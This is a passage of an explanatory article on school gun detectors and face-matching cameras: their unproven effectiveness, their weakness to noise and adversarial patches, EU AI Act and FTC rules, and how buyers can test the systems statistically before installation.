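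Baltimore County councilman Julian Jones said after the Kenwood incident that officials had shown him cases where Omnilert helped "prevent bad outcomes". The district's statement includes no details of these cases. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such a system has ever prevented a school shooting. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

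The systems may sometimes help, despite the lack of evidence. Their effect is hard to establish because school shootings are rare, and when police stop someone with a gun, nobody can be certain what would have happened otherwise. But the companies could publish figures more useful to buyers than alert counts, above all the share of guns that the software misses in tests on installed cameras. That share is hard to measure from real incidents because a missed gun produces no alert.

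### Firearm detectors on poor pictures

The errors at Kenwood and with the clarinet were accidental, and none of the accounts suggests that anyone at Antioch used a computed pattern to fool the software. The research on firearm detectors also deals almost entirely with accidental errors. Corral-Sanz and colleagues trained a detector only on clean pictures, then tested it on pictures they had digitally degraded with noise, blur, darkness, blocked areas or a smaller image size.

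Noise made of random black and white pixels did by far the most harm. Even the lowest level tested more than doubled the number of guns the detector missed. Noise affected the detection of handguns more than long guns. Blur and randomly placed blocked areas did much less harm, though the blocked areas also caused more false detections.

The effect of noise may be smaller on real cameras, which normally filter out some of it before they send the picture. The network was also not trained on noisy pictures, and one that was would probably do better. Even so, a detector can do well on clean pictures and fail on slightly worse ones without making many more false detections, so a school that judged the system by its false alarms would not notice the problem.

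These tests are also weak evidence of how well a detector resists deliberate attacks. The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, so a detector that tolerates blur and noise may still be easy to fool with a pattern computed so that its effects add up.

### Deliberate attacks

There seems to be no published study devoted to physical attacks on weapon detectors. A 2023 survey of physical attacks on surveillance by Nguyen and colleagues covers detection, identification, tracking and action recognition, but does not treat weapon detection as a separate task. Almost everything known about such attacks is therefore inferred from research on people and other objects.

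Aljaberi's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness in Video Surveillance* (2025), is closer to the school-camera setting than most studies because it tested a detector on surveillance video. Aljaberi trained a network to alter pictures so that they still looked realistic but a YOLO detector failed on them. The attack fooled the detector over 92% of the time on still images and 81% on video. The thesis also tested a defence that corrects the detector by tracking objects over time. This raised accuracy under attack from 85% to 90.5% on COCO, but against the strongest attacks accuracy fell in some cases from 92% to less than 5%.

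The undefended detector's 85% accuracy in one test and the 92% fooling rate in another show how much the results depend on the strength of the attack and how they are counted. More importantly, the attack was digital, so it would require access to the video signal, and the targets were ordinary objects. The thesis supports the idea that tracking helps more against weaker attacks than strong ones, but it doesn't measure how a gun detector would perform.

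Some findings about person detectors probably apply to gun detectors too. Published weapon detectors use the same kinds of network, often a YOLO model with extra training on guns, so an attacker with a copy could use its gradients to design an attack. It would be surprising if these detectors were immune. The size of the effect on an installed system is much less certain. Vendors train their own models, so an outsider would have to rely on a transfer attack, which is developed on a different model, and the success of clothing patterns on unfamiliar person detectors ranged from about 1% to 99%. Results for a whole person also may not apply to an object a few pixels long.

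If an attack causes a false alarm, a human reviewer can look at the picture and cancel the alert, although Kenwood shows that the cancellation also has to reach everyone. Human review doesn't help if an attack hides a gun from the software, because the reviewer receives nothing. Temporal confirmation has a similar weakness, since it can suppress the alarm for a real gun that the detector finds only occasionally.

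Defences designed for person detectors may not work for gun detectors either. Some patch filters cover any part of the picture that looks unlike the ordinary scenes they learned from. A gun in a school corridor is also unusual, so such a filter might hide the gun from the detector. Nobody seems to have tested this. Before adding a filter, a vendor would have to check how many real guns it hides when there is no attack.

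## Legal requirements and testing before installation

Whether a vendor has to make such checks depends on where it sells the system and what the system is for. The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to withstand deliberate attacks, but while most watchlist cameras fall into this category, gun detectors apparently don't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against a scanner company for its advertising, but this approach doesn't reach vendors who make no claims about robustness. In both places, buyers who want to know how well a system withstands attacks will probably have to test it themselves.

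### What Article 15 requires

According to *Article 15*, the European Commission's copy of that article of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Most researchers use these terms differently from the Act, which covers errors and faults under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Vendors must take measures, "where appropriate", against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article calls these adversarial examples or model evasion, so it clearly covers adversarial patches. It doesn't mention presentation attacks, but a mask worn to defeat a face matcher also seems to fit the wording.

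The article sets no numerical limits and requires only that a system's measures suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". Vendors must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. But the article does not establish whether a system complies if a known patterned shirt hides its wearer from the system in 20% of walks past the camera.

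The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July 2026, sets out another way to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, can count as meeting them, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A buyer should therefore ask whether the declaration covers adversarial inputs or only ordinary software security.

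### Which surveillance systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and classification depends on the purpose the vendor intends. The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. The draft is not binding. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

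| Use | High-risk under the draft? |
| --- | --- |
| Ceiling cameras that match passers-by against a database | Yes |
| Matching recorded footage against a database after an incident | Yes |
| Face matching at a stadium entrance where people step up to the camera to get in | No |
| Liveness check at a passport gate that only compares travellers with their own documents | No |
| Liveness check in a border system that detects, tracks or identifies people more widely | Yes |
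| Detecting weapons or suspicious parcels for the police | Generally no |
| Detecting a posture that suggests someone is holding a weapon | Generally no |

Face matching falls under the rules for "remote biometric identification" if it is meant to identify people by comparing their faces with a database, without their active involvement. A sign telling people about the cameras doesn't count as active involvement. The same matcher could therefore be high-risk on a station ceiling but not at a turnstile where people actively take part in the check. The Act bans police from using live face matching in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating suspects in serious crimes. Systems used under these exceptions are high-risk.

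The draft treats several AI systems as one when they together influence a decision about someone. A person detector that feeds a watchlist matcher would presumably count as part of the high-risk system, so the vendor would have to consider shirts that fool the detector as well as glasses that fool the matcher. Vendors can exempt some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but adding a human reviewer is not enough to exempt a system.

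The draft leaves out weapon detection on the grounds that it is neither biometrics nor one of the listed law enforcement uses. The European Commission explains that those uses mainly concern systems that police apply directly to people or that can materially influence decisions. This is a weak reason for leaving out gun detectors, since the alert at Kenwood High School influenced a decision to send armed officers to four teenagers. Another entry in Annex III, which covers the dispatch of emergency services, might still apply to a gun detector that automatically sends for the police. Detectors that protect critical infrastructure, such as a waterworks, raise a similar question.

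### Later dates and missing standards

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Vendors therefore do not have to meet Article 15 yet.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole product line, so a vendor that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. A shopping centre could therefore keep an old face matcher indefinitely, but systems intended for public authorities, such as the police, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption may also discourage improvements. If retraining a matcher to resist patches counted as a significant change, the vendor would have to bring the whole product up to the new requirements.

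The European Union's reasons for the delay include late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. A vendor that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. Until such a standard exists for adversarial inputs, vendors and regulators have to decide for themselves which attacks to test and how many failures are acceptable.

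### The FTC's case against Evolv

In November 2024, the FTC accused the American company Evolv of deceptively marketing Evolv Express, which is a walk-through entrance scanner, not a camera system. According to *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), Evolv allegedly made false or unsupported claims that the scanner detected all weapons, ignored harmless items and did both better than metal detectors. Evolv also said customers could cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

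The FTC pointed to a 2022 stabbing at a school in Utica, New York, where a student carried a hunting knife through the scanners in a backpack and later attacked a classmate with it. Undark reports that the district replaced the scanners with metal detectors. The scanners have also found weapons, including a loaded gun in a student's backpack in January 2025.

On 5 December 2024, a federal court approved a settlement in which Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) lets Evolv make claims about detection, accuracy, false alarms, test results or its use of AI only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Such evidence must be gathered and evaluated objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The rule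 covers any product Evolv sells, so it would also apply to a camera system.

The order imposed no fine. It let some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them, a remedy Holyoak did not support. It did not give this option to schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, presumably because they had already been able to see how well the scanners worked.

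The order binds only Evolv, but the underlying ban on deceptive marketing also applies to other companies. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that claims about technology "need to be backed up". Under the order's standard, a vendor that advertised a detector as resistant to adversarial attacks would need more than a good result against the 2019 patch. It would arguably also need tests against adaptive attacks, since specialists don't accept a defence as robust without them. State and local purchasing rules may add further requirements.

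### Choosing the attacks

A test before installation should start with a written description of the attacker. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning provides a framework for this, sorting attacks by when they happen (during training or afterwards) and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Patches and masks are evasion attacks, which change the input to a trained model. A test at the camera covers only evasion attacks, not poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, or privacy attacks, which extract information from the model.

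The taxonomy also separates attacks on integrity, which make the system give a wrong answer, from attacks on availability, which make it unusable. Hiding from a person detector is an attack on integrity, while setting off so many false alarms that the guards stop responding is an attack on the availability of the whole system, even though each alarm is also a wrong answer. An operator worried about both kinds of attack needs a separate test for each.

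The attacker's knowledge determines who can carry out the test. A passer-by is limited to transfer attacks, but another customer of the same vendor may be able to query the product, and a former employee might have a copy of the model. Testers should also define in advance what counts as a successful attack, such as an enrolled volunteer crossing the whole camera zone without triggering a correct alert, so that they aren't tempted to choose the definition that makes the system look best.

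### Filming at the site

The test should use the cameras the operator will use, at their real height and angle, with the same compression and frame rate. It should cover the distances at which people normally appear and the worst light the system has to work in, including infrared light if the cameras run at night. A digital test can be a useful first screening. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM started, includes patch attacks on object detectors, and NIST's free platform Dioptra can run attacks on a model and record the results. But *AdvReal* cites research suggesting that patches may be less dangerous than people had believed and that success in simple simulations doesn't necessarily carry over to real scenes.

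Testers can print published adversarial patterns and ask volunteers to walk past the cameras with them. The volunteers should differ in height, build and skin colour. Each should also walk past in ordinary clothes, and again with a plain or randomly coloured item of the same size and shape as the pattern. These controls separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the person. Testers should put the walks in random order so that, for instance, they don't test all the adversarial patterns in fading afternoon light.

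### Testing the whole chain

Volunteers on a test watchlist could make 100 walks past the camera with no accessory, 100 with a plain one and 100 with one bearing a computed adversarial pattern. Each walk should run through everything the operator will use, including the tracker, temporal confirmation and human review. Recording the result at each stage shows where the system fails.

| Walks out of 100 | No accessory | Plain accessory | Computed accessory |
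| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software detects the face | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| Software also sends the right alert | 90 | 81 | 48 |
| Officer also confirms it | 88 | 78 | 45 |

The chance that a walk ends in a confirmed alert is the product of the chances at each stage. For the computed accessory, this is

$$\frac{96}{100}\times\frac{48}{96}\times\frac{45}{48}=0.45$$

In this invented example, confirmed alerts fall by 43 percentage points: 10 from the plain accessory and 33 from the pattern. Nearly all of the loss happens at the matcher, so buying a better face detector would help little. With only 100 walks, the 45% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, even if the walks are independent.

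Reviewers tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so testers should mix test alerts in with ordinary ones. Tests of gun detectors need stricter precautions. Testers should use inert replicas in an empty building, and they must tell the police and their dispatchers in advance. A reviewer should also cancel a test alert to check that the cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert, because at Kenwood it did not.

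### Adding an adaptive attack

Tests with published patterns only show how the system handles attacks that its developers could have prepared for. A specialist team should also compute a new attack with full knowledge of the product, including any patch filter, because filters that stop familiar patches often do much worse against attacks designed around them. This usually requires the vendor's cooperation. If the vendor refuses to share the model, the team can compute the attack on a similar one, but if that attack fails against the product, it is much weaker evidence that the product is secure, because a slightly different pattern may still work.

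The test report should state how long the team worked and what access it had, because finding no successful attack in an afternoon is weak evidence of security compared with finding none in a month with a copy of the model. For gun detectors in particular, the vendor or a specialist laboratory should run the tests under confidentiality, keep the patterns out of public reports and destroy any prints afterwards.

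### How many trials are enough

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If an attack really works with probability $p$, the chance that it fails in all of $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the attack never succeeds in 300 trials, the tester can be 95% confident that it works less than about 1% of the time. With 30 trials, the limit is 10%. A single success in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, so testers should fix the number of trials in advance instead of stopping when the results look favorable.

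The same rule applies to laboratory certificates. The face recognition device in iBeta's Level 2 letter accepted none of 750 fakes, 150 of each type. If the presentations were independent, this supports an upper limit of 2% on the acceptance rate for each type, rather than the 0.4% obtained by pooling all 750.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Three hundred frames of one walk are not 300 trials, and neither are 300 walks by one person. If each volunteer makes $m$ walks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two walks by the same volunteer, the test is worth roughly

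$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. For 10 volunteers with 30 walks each and a correlation of 0.1, this is $300/3.9$, or about 77, and the limit rises from 1% to about 4%. If the result depended entirely on who was walking, the test would be worth only 10 trials, and the limit would be close to 30%. More volunteers are therefore usually worth more than extra walks by the same ones.

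Even a large test can only set an upper limit on the failure rate for the attacks and conditions that the testers tried. A system that withstands one adversarial shirt on 300 test walks may fail on the first walk with another, because an attacker may deliberately choose a shirt that the testers didn't try.

### After each update

A new model version, camera or confidence threshold can change any of these results. Repeating the whole test each time would be expensive. If the testers keep the original video, they can replay it through a new version of the software in a few hours, but they would have to film again if the camera or its settings changed.

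Replaying old footage mainly checks that the new version hasn't become worse against known attacks. It can't show that the new version resists new attacks, since the vendor may have trained it on the patterns in the footage. The specialist team therefore also has to attack the updated model, at least after a major change. Many vendors update their software remotely, so the contract should give the buyer notice of each update and the right to keep the old version running until the new one has passed testing.
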